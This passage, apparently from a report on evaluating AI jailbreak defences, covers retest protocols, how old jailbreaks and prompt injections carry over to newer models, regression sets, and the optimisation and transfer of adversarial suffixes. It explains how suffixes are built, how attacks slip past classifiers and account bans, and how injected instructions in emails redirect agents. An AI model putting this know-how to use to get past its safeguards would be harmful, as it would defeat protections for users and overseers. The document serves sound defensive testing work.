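Developers have two reasons to offer this access. Testers find more with it, and OpenAI argues that it lets them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would. The developer also learns why an attack worked and can repair the right layer. But developers point out that real attackers have none of this information, so the hours a grey-box tester needs are a poor estimate of what an outsider would need. OpenAI makes this argument about its own automated searches, where privileged access made jailbreaks easier to discover.

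From a tester's point of view, the access makes up for a lack of time. A testing team has a few weeks, while the very large number of people it stands in for will have months and can share what they find. UK AISI's forecast of further jailbreaks concerns weaknesses in the system that exist whether or not anyone can see the verdicts.

Account bans can make an attack much harder to develop than to use. Suppose that developing an attack takes 300 blocked attempts and that the company bans an account after 20. An outsider would need about 15 accounts, which the company might link to one another. If the finished attack is blocked only one time in ten, a single account could use it about 200 times before being banned. The grey-box tester who worked without bans has therefore greatly underestimated how hard the attack is to develop, but not necessarily how hard it is to use.

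Grey-box access therefore helps testers find flaws before release, but it is a poor way to estimate how soon an outsider would find them. Testers can learn more about that by asking a second team that doesn't know the attack to look for one, using ordinary accounts and with account bans enforced. If that team fails, the company has some evidence that the flaw is hard to find, but it still has to fix it, because someone may leak the attack or find it by luck.

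### Shrinking test windows

Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks to test a model before launch. Canal said companies racing to release models have cut this to as little as five days. That is far less than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

This is one evaluator's account, and "as little as" describes the worst case. The private teams had longer that summer, with about five weeks of access to GPT-5.6 before its general release on July 9. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI released the models to a small group of trusted partners on June 26, at the US government's request. Testers therefore had about three weeks before any outside customer had the model, and nearly two more before the general release.

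Five days can be enough to find a jailbreak, as UK AISI's six hours with GPT-5.5 show. But a short test that finds nothing is weak evidence. If a single expert finds universal jailbreaks in a system at a steady average rate of one per 40 hours of work, the chance of finding none in T hours is

e^(−T/40)

The expert would find nothing 37% of the time in a 40-hour week, and less than 1% of the time in five such weeks.

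Short windows also leave little time for repairs. The developer has to reproduce the attack, change the safeguards, check that they don't block too many harmless requests, and give testers a new build. If a wrongly configured build takes two days to replace, that uses up 40% of a five-day window but only about 6% of a five-week one. Some safeguards may also still be changing at the end of the window. Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI was running a new wave of internal red-teaming.

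One remedy is to stop tying tests to launches. According to OpenAI, UK AISI began working on the company's biological safeguards in May 2025 as part of an ongoing collaboration covering both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Under such an arrangement, testers can retry old findings on the released version. This protects customers later than a pre-launch fix would, but it avoids testing a system that is still changing.

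### A retest protocol

The following procedure uses the measurements described earlier and adds steps for testing a later build of the same model. If time is short, testers should do the steps in order, because the early ones are quick and the later results mean little without them.

1. Identify the build. Record the model version, the classifier and policy versions, the system prompt, the interface, the type of access and whether account bans are on. Ask the developer to state in writing how this build differs from the planned release.
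2. Check the configuration before attacking. Send some requests that the final safeguards should block and some harmless ones that they should allow. Unexpected results may mean that the build is wrong. Such mistakes happen in ordinary testing too: OpenAI had to correct Astra's published scores on a health test because of a misconfigured evaluation.
3. Rerun every successful attack unchanged, with the same tasks and number of attempts. If the original test build is still available, run the attack there as well. An attack that now fails on both builds may have failed because of an error in the retest.
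4. Find out which layer stopped it. Where the developer allows, run the attack again with the classifiers recording their verdicts but not blocking. An attack that only one classifier stops could return if the developer loosens that classifier.
5. Try variants. Reword the attack, apply the same method to new forbidden tasks, and use it in longer pieces of work. The person who writes the variants should not know how the developer fixed the flaw, so that they don't unconsciously avoid or target the fix.
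6. Include attacks that nearly worked. Government testers working with Anthropic built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into a universal one, so a partial success on the test build may be the start of a serious attack on the release.
7. Search for a new attack for a fixed time, at least as long as the original took to find. If the first took six hours and the team finds another in five, the fix has made little difference to a skilled attacker. If it finds none in 60, the fix has probably helped.
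8. Repeat steps 2, 3 and 5 on the public version after launch, from an ordinary account with bans in force.

Step 8 needs repeating because released models change. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, the month after they came out.

Testers often won't complete all eight steps. They can still publish a useful result if they limit the claim to what they did.

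| What the testers did | What they may claim |
|---|---|
| Found an attack on a test build and did not retest it | The attack worked on that build on that date. Its effect on the released version is unknown. |
| Received the developer's word that it had fixed the flaw | The developer reports a fix, which no outsider has confirmed. |
| Reran the exact attack on a late build, but not the final one | The fix stopped that attack on the late build. Later changes could have affected it. |
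| Reran the exact attack on the released version without success | That attack no longer works there, within the limits set by the number of attempts. Variants may still work. |
| Tried the attack and its variants on the released version without success | The fix covers the variants tried and probably others close to them. |
| Also searched for new attacks without success | A team with the stated skill, access and hours found no jailbreak that met the stated threshold. |

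Based on its own evidence alone, UK AISI's result for GPT-5.5 belongs in the first row. A developer that wants a stronger statement has to give testers a working copy of the final configuration and enough time to attack it.

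## Checking old findings against later versions

When a developer replaces a model, testers rarely have enough time to start again. They have a file of attacks that worked on the old model, but it doesn't include their know-how. Exact prompts are the part of the file that takes the least effort to rerun, but they are also the easiest for the developer to block. Methods tend to keep working longer than exact prompts.

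### Exact prompts after retraining

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both stages are partly random, so an exact prompt can stop working on a later version even if nobody tried to block it.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this randomness matters. They took 75 small models, three for each of 25 collections of pretraining data, and gave two copies of each the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They ran about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on all 150 models.

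A prompt counted as reliable on a model if it got past refusal at least nine times in ten. When only the safety training was repeated, 75.0% of the prompts that were reliable on the first model were also reliable on the second. With a new pretraining run on the same data, the figure was 60.9%, and with a run on different data it was 58.7%.

A prompt that is no longer reliable may still work often. The prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from a new pretraining run, but the ranking of attacks changed much more. Of 91 attack templates, the best one on a given model was still the best in 67% of cases after new safety training, but in only 27% after new pretraining. A tester who saves only the most successful attack will therefore often not have the best one for the next generation.

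These models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models, and no classifiers. The automated grader also missed many refusals. Most importantly, nobody had tried to fix the weaknesses, whereas a real developer trains against the attacks that testers report. Exact prompts probably carry over less often in practice, especially reported ones. Testers should ask the developer whether a new version comes from a new pretraining run, because the version number doesn't show this.

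### Known prompt injections from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

Developers rarely publish results for the same attacks on many successive models. OpenAI did so for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, an email that a user asks an assistant to summarise might contain instructions to send the user's files to a stranger.

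OpenAI tested known injections that reach the model through connectors, which link it to services such as email. It also tested stronger attacks, in largely the same format, on models using search and other software functions. The scores measure how well each model resisted, with 1 as the maximum.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
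| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

Almost none of the connector attacks that worked on GPT-5.1 would still threaten GPT-5.5. But resistance to the stronger attacks improved much more slowly. GPT-5.2 scored 0.971 on connectors and only 0.568 on search and function-calling. Modest improvements to the same kind of attack still worked about four times in ten, so the connector score alone would have made the problem look nearly solved when it wasn't.

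### Why old attacks overstate resistance

A model trained on known attacks may learn to recognise those attacks without learning to resist the general strategy. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives this as one reason defences fail, since training on generated attacks leaves gaps for any strategy the examples don't cover. Some of the defences with the best results against fixed injections let through up to 50.0% of attacks once the attacker adapted to them. The adaptive tests used a subset of 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the 50.0% is not an estimate for all cases.

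Defences that stop known jailbreaks can fail against attacks chosen or adapted to beat them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) covers 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. Attacks chosen to suit each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed about a third of the time against an attacker that adapted.

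Most of these defences are research systems, and commercial models have several layers of safeguards, so the same percentages may not apply to them. But GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar gap. It scored 1.000 on the known connector attacks, while OpenAI reports that a different collection of injections, tried by the testing company Gray Swan, had an estimated success rate of 27.0% within 15 attempts per scenario. The extra attempts explain part of that gap, and the different attacks and settings explain the rest.

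A high score on old attacks shows that the developer has dealt with those attacks, but a tester can learn whether the model resists new ones only by trying them.

### Old methods on successive versions

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, using 60 malicious questions. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was complete and on topic. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within the same family. Some small models resisted better than large ones, but only because they couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions.

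The decline is uneven, however. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The attacks included fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates, and a single persuasive rewording of the request. In a third method, tree search, an attacking model tried many rewordings and developed the most promising ones. An answer counted as harmful if at least four of five AI judges judged it harmful.

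| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises had almost stopped working, but tree search still worked on all three models. Persuasion almost never worked on Fable 5 but was 18 times as successful on its direct successor, Fable 5.1.

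Some of that increase may come from the test itself. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and did not rerun it on Fable 5. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded at similar rates on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (9.7% and 12.1%), but persuasion's success rate still rose from 0.7% to 9.5%. A stronger attacker should also do better everywhere, but tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Fable 5.1 is therefore probably easier to persuade, although the size of the change is uncertain.

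The methods also worked on different subjects from one model to the next. Across persuasion and tree search combined, requests about developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Requests about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1. A tester who retried the old methods only on subjects where they had worked before would have missed Fable 5.1's worst weakness.

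An old jailbreak that still works can also do more harm on a stronger model, because the attacker gets better help. Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbroken Claude model typically answers science questions about as well as an unjailbroken one that is one or two levels less capable.

### How quickly attackers' methods change

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested an old detector on newer attacks. Its dataset contained 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks were all written by people, and each fit in a single message and could be used with any harmful request.

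Researchers trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They also retrained a second version every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels. With both detectors set to wrongly flag one harmless request in a thousand, the retrained one missed about 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the fixed one.

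The fixed detector still recognised the great majority of jailbreaks nine months later, which suggests that most new ones resembled old ones. A method found in one version's tests may therefore remain typical of what attackers use for months. But the data probably understate how quickly jailbreaks changed. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from only 76 templates on one website. Piet and colleagues sampled these templates partly by their accumulated votes, so a popular one could keep appearing after it had stopped working.

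The retrained detector did worse on new kinds of attack, catching only 10% to 14% of the successful prompts from two automated methods that were not in its training data. A collection of old jailbreaks can still represent ordinary attacks reasonably well even if it contains nothing like the next new kind.

The study did not test old jailbreaks on newer models. It does show that developers can keep a classifier up to date with far fewer resources than they need to retrain the main model, so old prompts may stop working between versions.

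### What UK AISI's attack times show about know-how

Davies compared how long UK AISI's team took to find universal jailbreaks for two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes and the second took over seven hours. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort for certain kinds of malicious request and says it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

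The two times measure somewhat different things. On the earlier model, the team spent most of the 10 minutes reusing a public attack it already knew. The seven hours on the later model probably include developing something new, since the team would presumably have found out just as quickly if a known attack had worked. The team may also have become more skilled, since Davies says that its attacks grow more sophisticated whenever defences improve. If so, the 40-fold difference understates how much the safeguards had improved.

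But two models are a small sample, and jailbreak times vary just as much for other reasons. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Among different developers' latest models, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The time also hasn't kept growing 40-fold every six months. UK AISI later needed six hours for a cybersecurity jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and often only hours for GPT-5.6.

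A more capable successor is not necessarily harder to break. In a competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, Davies found that differences in models' general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the progress to deliberate investment in defences such as separate classifiers and extra training. OpenAI's injection results fit this, since the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra resisted slightly better than the flagship Sol. Testers predicting whether old findings will still work should therefore look first at what the developer changed in the safeguards, and then at how much more capable the model has become.

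None of these times isolates the effect of experience with earlier models. OpenAI goes back to the same red teams because they build on their earlier work, which is a reason to expect know-how to carry over. A developer could measure the effect by giving a new version to two teams with similar general skill, only one of which has attacked its earlier models. If the experienced team finds a universal jailbreak in six hours and the other takes 30, the difference is a rough estimate of how much time the experience saved. Each side would need several testers, because the length of a single search depends heavily on luck.

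### How OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest published difference was in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, in which OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes fixed jailbreak tests covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI had attacking models write the prompts to break its earlier models, and says it therefore expected those models to do worse. Choosing prompts this way can make a new model look better even when it isn't. Suppose two models are equally robust and each fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts, 50 of which are the same for both. If a tester keeps only the 100 prompts that broke the old model, the old model resists none of them and the new model resists half.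 If the tester keeps the 100 that broke the new model instead, the old model looks better by the same margin.

Half of OpenAI's prompts came from an attacker that had not produced any of Astra's training data. This helps show whether Astra learned more than its training examples, but it doesn't remove the bias, because that attacker was also trying to break older models. A tester can remove the bias by collecting equal numbers of attacks developed against each model or by running new attacks on both.

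OpenAI did run new attacks on both models, using automated attackers that hold a conversation and adapt to the model's answers. A model passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Astra did better than its predecessors, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones used in its training. On an earlier version of this kind of test, Sol had done about as well as GPT-5.5, so newer models don't always do better. Neither the fixed nor the adaptive test included the classifiers and other safeguards that customers face.

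OpenAI tested prompt injection with GPT-Red, an attacking model that improves by trial and error. Resistance to injections hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the result may be a weaker guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar attackers. Gray Swan's 1,810 injections are better evidence. The company had collected them by April 2026, before OpenAI released either model, so the selection probably didn't favour either one. Their estimated success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% against Sol to 8.5% against Astra.

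Together, the results make it likely that Astra resists attacks better than Sol, but the gap between 59% and 91.5% is a less reliable measure of how much better. Even some of Gray Swan's older attacks succeeded against Astra.

### Keeping a regression set

A regression set is a collection of old attacks that a tester reruns on every new version to check that fixed weaknesses have not come back. OpenAI used one to check that Astra resisted the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and also ran a new round of automated red-teaming.

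Each entry in the set of saved attacks should contain the exact prompt, the method for producing similar prompts, the results on every version so far, and the safeguard that stopped it, if known. The set should include partly successful attacks along with the best ones, because which attacks work best may change with the next pretraining run. It should also cover a wide range of forbidden subjects. Access should be restricted because the set is a library of jailbreaks.

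A developer will probably train on every prompt it receives. Testers should still report everything they find, but they can use the same method to write extra prompts and withhold those. Trying the extra prompts on later versions then shows whether the developer blocked the method or only the reported examples.

The test conditions also have to stay the same. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that a change in how testers evaluate a model can be hard to tell apart from a change in the model. If the grader has to change, the tester should use the new one to regrade the previous model version's saved answers. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) argues for also testing the same attack in several contexts, because a result obtained without earlier conversation or special instructions may not hold with them.

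A few failures are not enough to retire an attack. The following rules are a reasonable starting point.

| Result on the new version | What to do with the entry |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt still works | Report it and keep it in every test. |
| The prompt fails, but others from the same method work | Add several of the new prompts. Keep the old one to check that its fix lasts. |
| The prompt and its variants all fail, at least 30 times each | Keep them for the next two versions. |
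| They fail on three versions in a row | Run them only on major releases and after large changes to the safeguards. |
| The model answers the request without an attack | Replace the request, which no longer tests the attack. |

Testers should keep retired attacks so they can rerun them on later models. A tester who had dropped persuasion after its 0.42% success rate on Fable 5 would have missed its renewed success on Fable 5.1. With Astra, OpenAI stopped reporting its connector and search tests because recent models had scored close to the maximum. That makes sense for measuring progress, but the tests cost little to run and could still show if a later model does worse.

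The set also needs new entries, or it will eventually contain only attacks that every model resists. *MobileJailBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate phones, offers one way to produce them. During testing, it focuses new attacks on the tasks where earlier ones failed. Between releases, it generates new tasks from the weaknesses found in testing.

If the set of attacks changes, model versions are hard to compare, because a lower score may only mean that the attacks have improved. Testers can keep a core of attacks fixed, report its results separately, and also run every new attack on the previous version while the developer keeps it available.

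## Adversarial suffixes and their transfer between models

An attack can also carry over to a model from a different developer. Much of the early evidence for this comes from adversarial suffixes, which are short, usually near-gibberish strings that an attacker adds to the end of a forbidden request to make a model answer it. A program builds the suffix using one or more source models. Suffixes are a clean test of transfer because a tester can then try the same string, unchanged, on any other model.

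### The result that started the research

Researchers had known for years that an image altered to fool one image-recognition system often fools others too. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found that attacks on chat models can also carry over from one model to another. They built suffixes on small open models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect, and tried them on commercial models that they could access only by sending requests.

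The program needs a goal that it can calculate. Zou and colleagues chose an opening in which the model agrees to the request, because "produce a harmful answer" doesn't work well as a goal when a request has many possible harmful answers. A model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to comply. The opening also restates the request, which stops the program from settling on a suffix that makes the model agree to something else.

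The program looks for the suffix s with the lowest value of

L(s) = − Σₘ Σᵢ log pₘ(yᵢ | xᵢ, s)

Here xᵢ is a forbidden request, yᵢ is the compliant opening for it, and pₘ(yᵢ | xᵢ, s) is the probability that source model m starts its answer with yᵢ, given the request and the suffix s. Summing over the requests i favours a universal suffix, and summing over the models m favours one that transfers.

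The logarithm heavily penalises a suffix that fails on any source model. Suppose one suffix produces the opening with a probability of 0.9 on one source model and 0.001 on another, while a second suffix does so with a probability of 0.3 on both. The first has the higher average probability, but its total is 7.0 (using natural logarithms) and the second's is 2.4. The program therefore selects the second suffix, which is less likely to depend on a quirk of one model.

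A suffix can still depend on something that only the source models share. Zou and colleagues saw signs of this in one run. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the suffix was still improving slightly on the source models.

### How unequal the transfer was

The source models were two sizes of Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers. One run also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. Zou and colleagues built each suffix using 25 requests and tested it on 388. The table gives the percentage of those 388 that got a harmful answer.

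| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Success with any of the four | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

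The bottom row contains the figures that people usually quote, which range from 2.1% to 86.6% for the same set of suffixes. It is also the row most favorable to the attacker, who gets four tries at each request. The attacker had even more tries against Google's PaLM 2, because Zou and colleagues collected eight answers from it each time and counted a success if any of them worked, whereas they set the OpenAI and Anthropic models to give a fixed answer. PaLM 2's 36.1% with a single suffix could therefore correspond to a success rate per answer as low as 5.4%.

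Adding Guanaco to the source models raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, the kind of gain that optimizing a suffix over more models should produce, but success on GPT-4 fell slightly. Only one suffix came from the larger set of source models, so luck could explain part of either change. Joining the suffixes into one long string greatly raised success on GPT-3.5 but more than halved it on PaLM 2. With the long string, GPT-4 more often replied by asking what the user meant. A tester therefore can't assume that a change that strengthens an attack on one model will strengthen it on another.

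GPT-3.5 may have been so vulnerable mainly because the source models were partial copies of it. Zou and colleagues point out that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and that attacks on image-recognition systems transfer much better between a model and its imitation than between independent models. If this explanation is right, the low figures for Claude 2 are weaker evidence of strong safeguards than they seem. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this by building suffixes on imitations of Claude. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, though, since Claude 1 and PaLM 2 were vulnerable too.

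Claude's chat website also had a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model, and Zou and colleagues thought the filter might have lowered their attacks' success rate.

A failed transfer could also be close to a success. One of the researchers took the 13.4% of requests that GPT-3.5 had resisted and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one, after which nearly all of them worked. The rewording makes this an adapted attack rather than a transfer, but the result would matter to anyone relying on GPT-3.5's resistance to those requests.

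### Safety training and resistance to suffixes

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, used 13 open models to test whether suffixes transfer to almost any model, as many readers had concluded from the 2023 result. They concentrated on open models because a commercial developer may have blocked known suffixes without announcing it or may run filters that outsiders can't see.

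They built three new suffixes on each of three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used. For each suffix, they measured how much it raised the success rate over the plain request. Some suffixes worked on other open models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but the average increase was zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling-β.

The developers of the models that resisted had all used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. The more vulnerable models had learned only by imitating example answers, including refusals. Suffixes built on the preference-trained models themselves did little better than transferred ones. Those built on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average. Suffixes also did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B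 versions of Llama 2 in either direction.

Plain requests did not reveal this difference. Meade and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 7B to imitate the answers of Meta's chat version. Across five collections of unsafe requests, the imitation gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time and the original never did. But imitation-trained models as a group were highly vulnerable to suffixes. The search found working suffixes faster on them, and most of those suffixes also worked on new requests on other subjects.

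Preference training alone is not a dependable defence. GPT-3.5 also had it, and Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to that model, although they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had also succeeded on 84% of new requests with a suffix built directly on Llama 2 7B. The two teams used different graders and requests, and Meade and colleagues chose more varied requests because the original collection was repetitive. It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from these choices.

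Nine suffixes are also a small sample. If each is equally likely to have some effect on a target, nine failures are consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 28% of such suffixes having an effect. An attacker can build thousands and keep the best. Meade and colleagues conclude that it is hard to reliably find suffixes that transfer consistently, but they leave open whether such suffixes exist for the models that resisted.

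### One source model and six targets

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) built suffixes on one preference-trained model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and tried them on six others. They used the 520 requests in AdvBench and the 100 in MaliciousInstruct. A model scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

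| Target model | Success on AdvBench | Success on MaliciousInstruct | Average harmfulness on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 1.4% | 3.0% | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.7% | 3.0% | 1.05 |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.3% | 96.0% | 3.23 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 96.1% | 95.0% | 3.24 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 87.0% | 1.80 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.0% | 1.53 |

Llama 2 13B Chat and Vicuna 13B make the most informative comparison. They are the same size, and this version of Vicuna started from the same pretrained Llama 2 model, so the gap between 1.4% and 92.3% must come mostly from what each developer did afterwards. Meta used preference training and Vicuna's developers did not, which fits what Meade and colleagues found. Llama 2 13B Chat was one of the two hardest targets even though it belongs to the same family as the source model, so a shared family name is a poor guide to whether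 a suffix will transfer.

Lin and colleagues give no baseline for plain requests, but Meade and colleagues found that the smaller Vicuna 7B gave harmful answers to 8% of plain requests from AdvBench and 35% of those from MaliciousInstruct. If Vicuna 13B behaves similarly, the suffix accounts for most of the 92.3% on AdvBench and a smaller share of the 96.0% on MaliciousInstruct.

The figures for the two OpenAI models are less reliable. An attack counted as a success if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, which is a lenient test. Harmfulness scores on o1-preview averaged 1.53, so the 43.3% of answers counted as successes can't have averaged more than about 2.2, and a score of 2 describes a warning or some general information. Success rates also depended heavily on the choice of requests. GPT-4's rate more than tripled from one collection to the other, so a single transfer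 rate for a target is hard to interpret without knowing which requests were used.

The 1.4% also comes from a weakened form of the attack, because Lin and colleagues did not use several models at once, to keep the comparison simple. With the settings that the attack's inventors recommend, they report 32.1% on Llama 2. A tester who saw only the 1.4% would have badly underestimated the risk.

Lin and colleagues think suffixes often fail to transfer because they fit the source model too closely. They removed parts of a prompt one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's interpretation of the user's intent. In their main example, the suffix had 63% of the total influence on the source model, leaving little for the harmful words in the request. On Llama 2 13B, the suffix's share fell to 35% and the harmful words regained much of their influence. Swapping the two halves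 of the suffix reduced its share to 40% even on the source model. The suffix seems to depend on an exact arrangement of fragments that suits one model, although one example isn't enough to establish how general this is.

### Internal activity that predicts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for measurable causes on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four small open models, they built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model.

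Their measurements rely on a "refusal direction" inside each model. While a model processes text, its internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. The refusal direction is

v = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

Earlier research had found that adding v to a model's activity makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting v makes it refuse fewer harmful ones. If a is the activity after a plain request and aₛ is the activity after the same request with a suffix, the three features are:

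- Refusal connectivity: a · v, or how strongly the plain request points towards refusal
- Suffix push: a · v − aₛ · v, or how far the suffix moves the model away from refusal
- Orthogonal shift: the size of the part of aₛ − a that is at right angles to v, or how much else the suffix changes

The suffix push was the most consistent predictor. With the other features at their average, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. Because success on Llama 2 is so rare, the 37-fold increase raises the chance of success for a typical request and suffix from about 0.06% to only about 2%.

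Requests that pointed more strongly towards refusal were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models, and on Vicuna this mattered more than the push. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect. When Ball and colleagues controlled for the other features, it helped on two models and hurt on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation on any model, so a suffix may also work on requests that don't resemble the one it was built for.

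Most of this evidence concerns transfer from one request to another on the same model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues analysed only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with 9,900 results in each direction. Llama 3.2 was harder to jailbreak, and its suffixes worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. The push again predicted success on Qwen, but there were too few successes in the other direction to identify any predictor.

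These correlations don't prove that the push causes success, so Ball and colleagues also intervened by having a model reword each request in ten ways. Versions that pointed more strongly towards refusal were harder to jailbreak, but only slightly, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

They then changed the program's goal to also reward a larger push, and tested the new suffixes on Llama 3.2. At the best of six settings, the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% (from 552 to 855 successes in 40,000 attempts). Rewarding the orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.45% to 2.65%, a difference of only 24 successes in 2,000 attempts. In both experiments, too strong a reward made the suffixes worse than the originals.

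The interventions support the idea that suffixes work partly by moving a model away from refusal, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. They also took place within one model, so they don't show that a larger shift away from refusal helps a suffix transfer to another developer's model. The features are of limited use for predicting transfer to a commercial model, because calculating them requires access to the model's internal activity.

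### Suffixes against the models of 2026

None of these success rates is a reliable guide to current commercial models. The newest commercial model in Lin and colleagues' comparison was o1-preview, from 2024, and developers have had years to train against suffixes. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing and expected their own examples to stop working.

The research still shows that an attacker can develop an attack without sending the target any requests. This makes account monitoring less effective against jailbreak development. Monitoring still helps, because a suffix that rarely transfers will often fail when the attacker tries it on the target, and repeated failures can get the account banned. If 2% of attempts succeed and the company bans an account after 20 blocked attempts, the attacker has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding before the ban.

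A developer's private classifier makes attacks harder because the attacker can't include it in the 2023 formula's sum, which contains only models whose probabilities the attacker can calculate. Zou and colleagues argued that filters would not help for long, because attackers in image recognition had always learned to beat the detector and the model together. But an attacker who can't examine the classifier has to build the suffix on a substitute and hope that it transfers to both the model and the classifier. If a suffix had a 30% chance of getting past the model's refusals and an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier, 3% of attempts would succeed.

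Suffixes are also easy to detect. Lin and colleagues tried a simple filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability, and it stopped every suffix that had worked on Llama 2 13B. This is weak evidence, since only about seven of the 520 had worked. The same filter lowered the success rate of an attack written in ordinary language only from 56.2% to 53.2%.

A classifier that reads the answer has a further advantage, because a suffix of this kind makes the model willing to answer but doesn't disguise the harmful text it writes. It is harder to predict how well classifiers that read internal activity would work. A successful suffix makes a harmful request look less harmful along the refusal direction, which could mislead a classifier that relied on that direction alone, but the large changes it causes elsewhere in the model's activity might equally reveal the attack.

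A model's resistance to suffixes is a poor predictor of its resistance to other attacks. Llama 2 13B Chat resisted 98.6% of the transferred suffixes, but the ordinary-language attack succeeded against it more than half the time. Lin and colleagues also designed an attack that only replaces words within the request, and by their lenient measure it succeeded every time.

The suffix studies also don't show that an attacker could get sustained help with a dangerous project. Meade and colleagues cut answers off after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. That is enough to see whether a model has started to comply, but far too short to judge whether its help would be useful.

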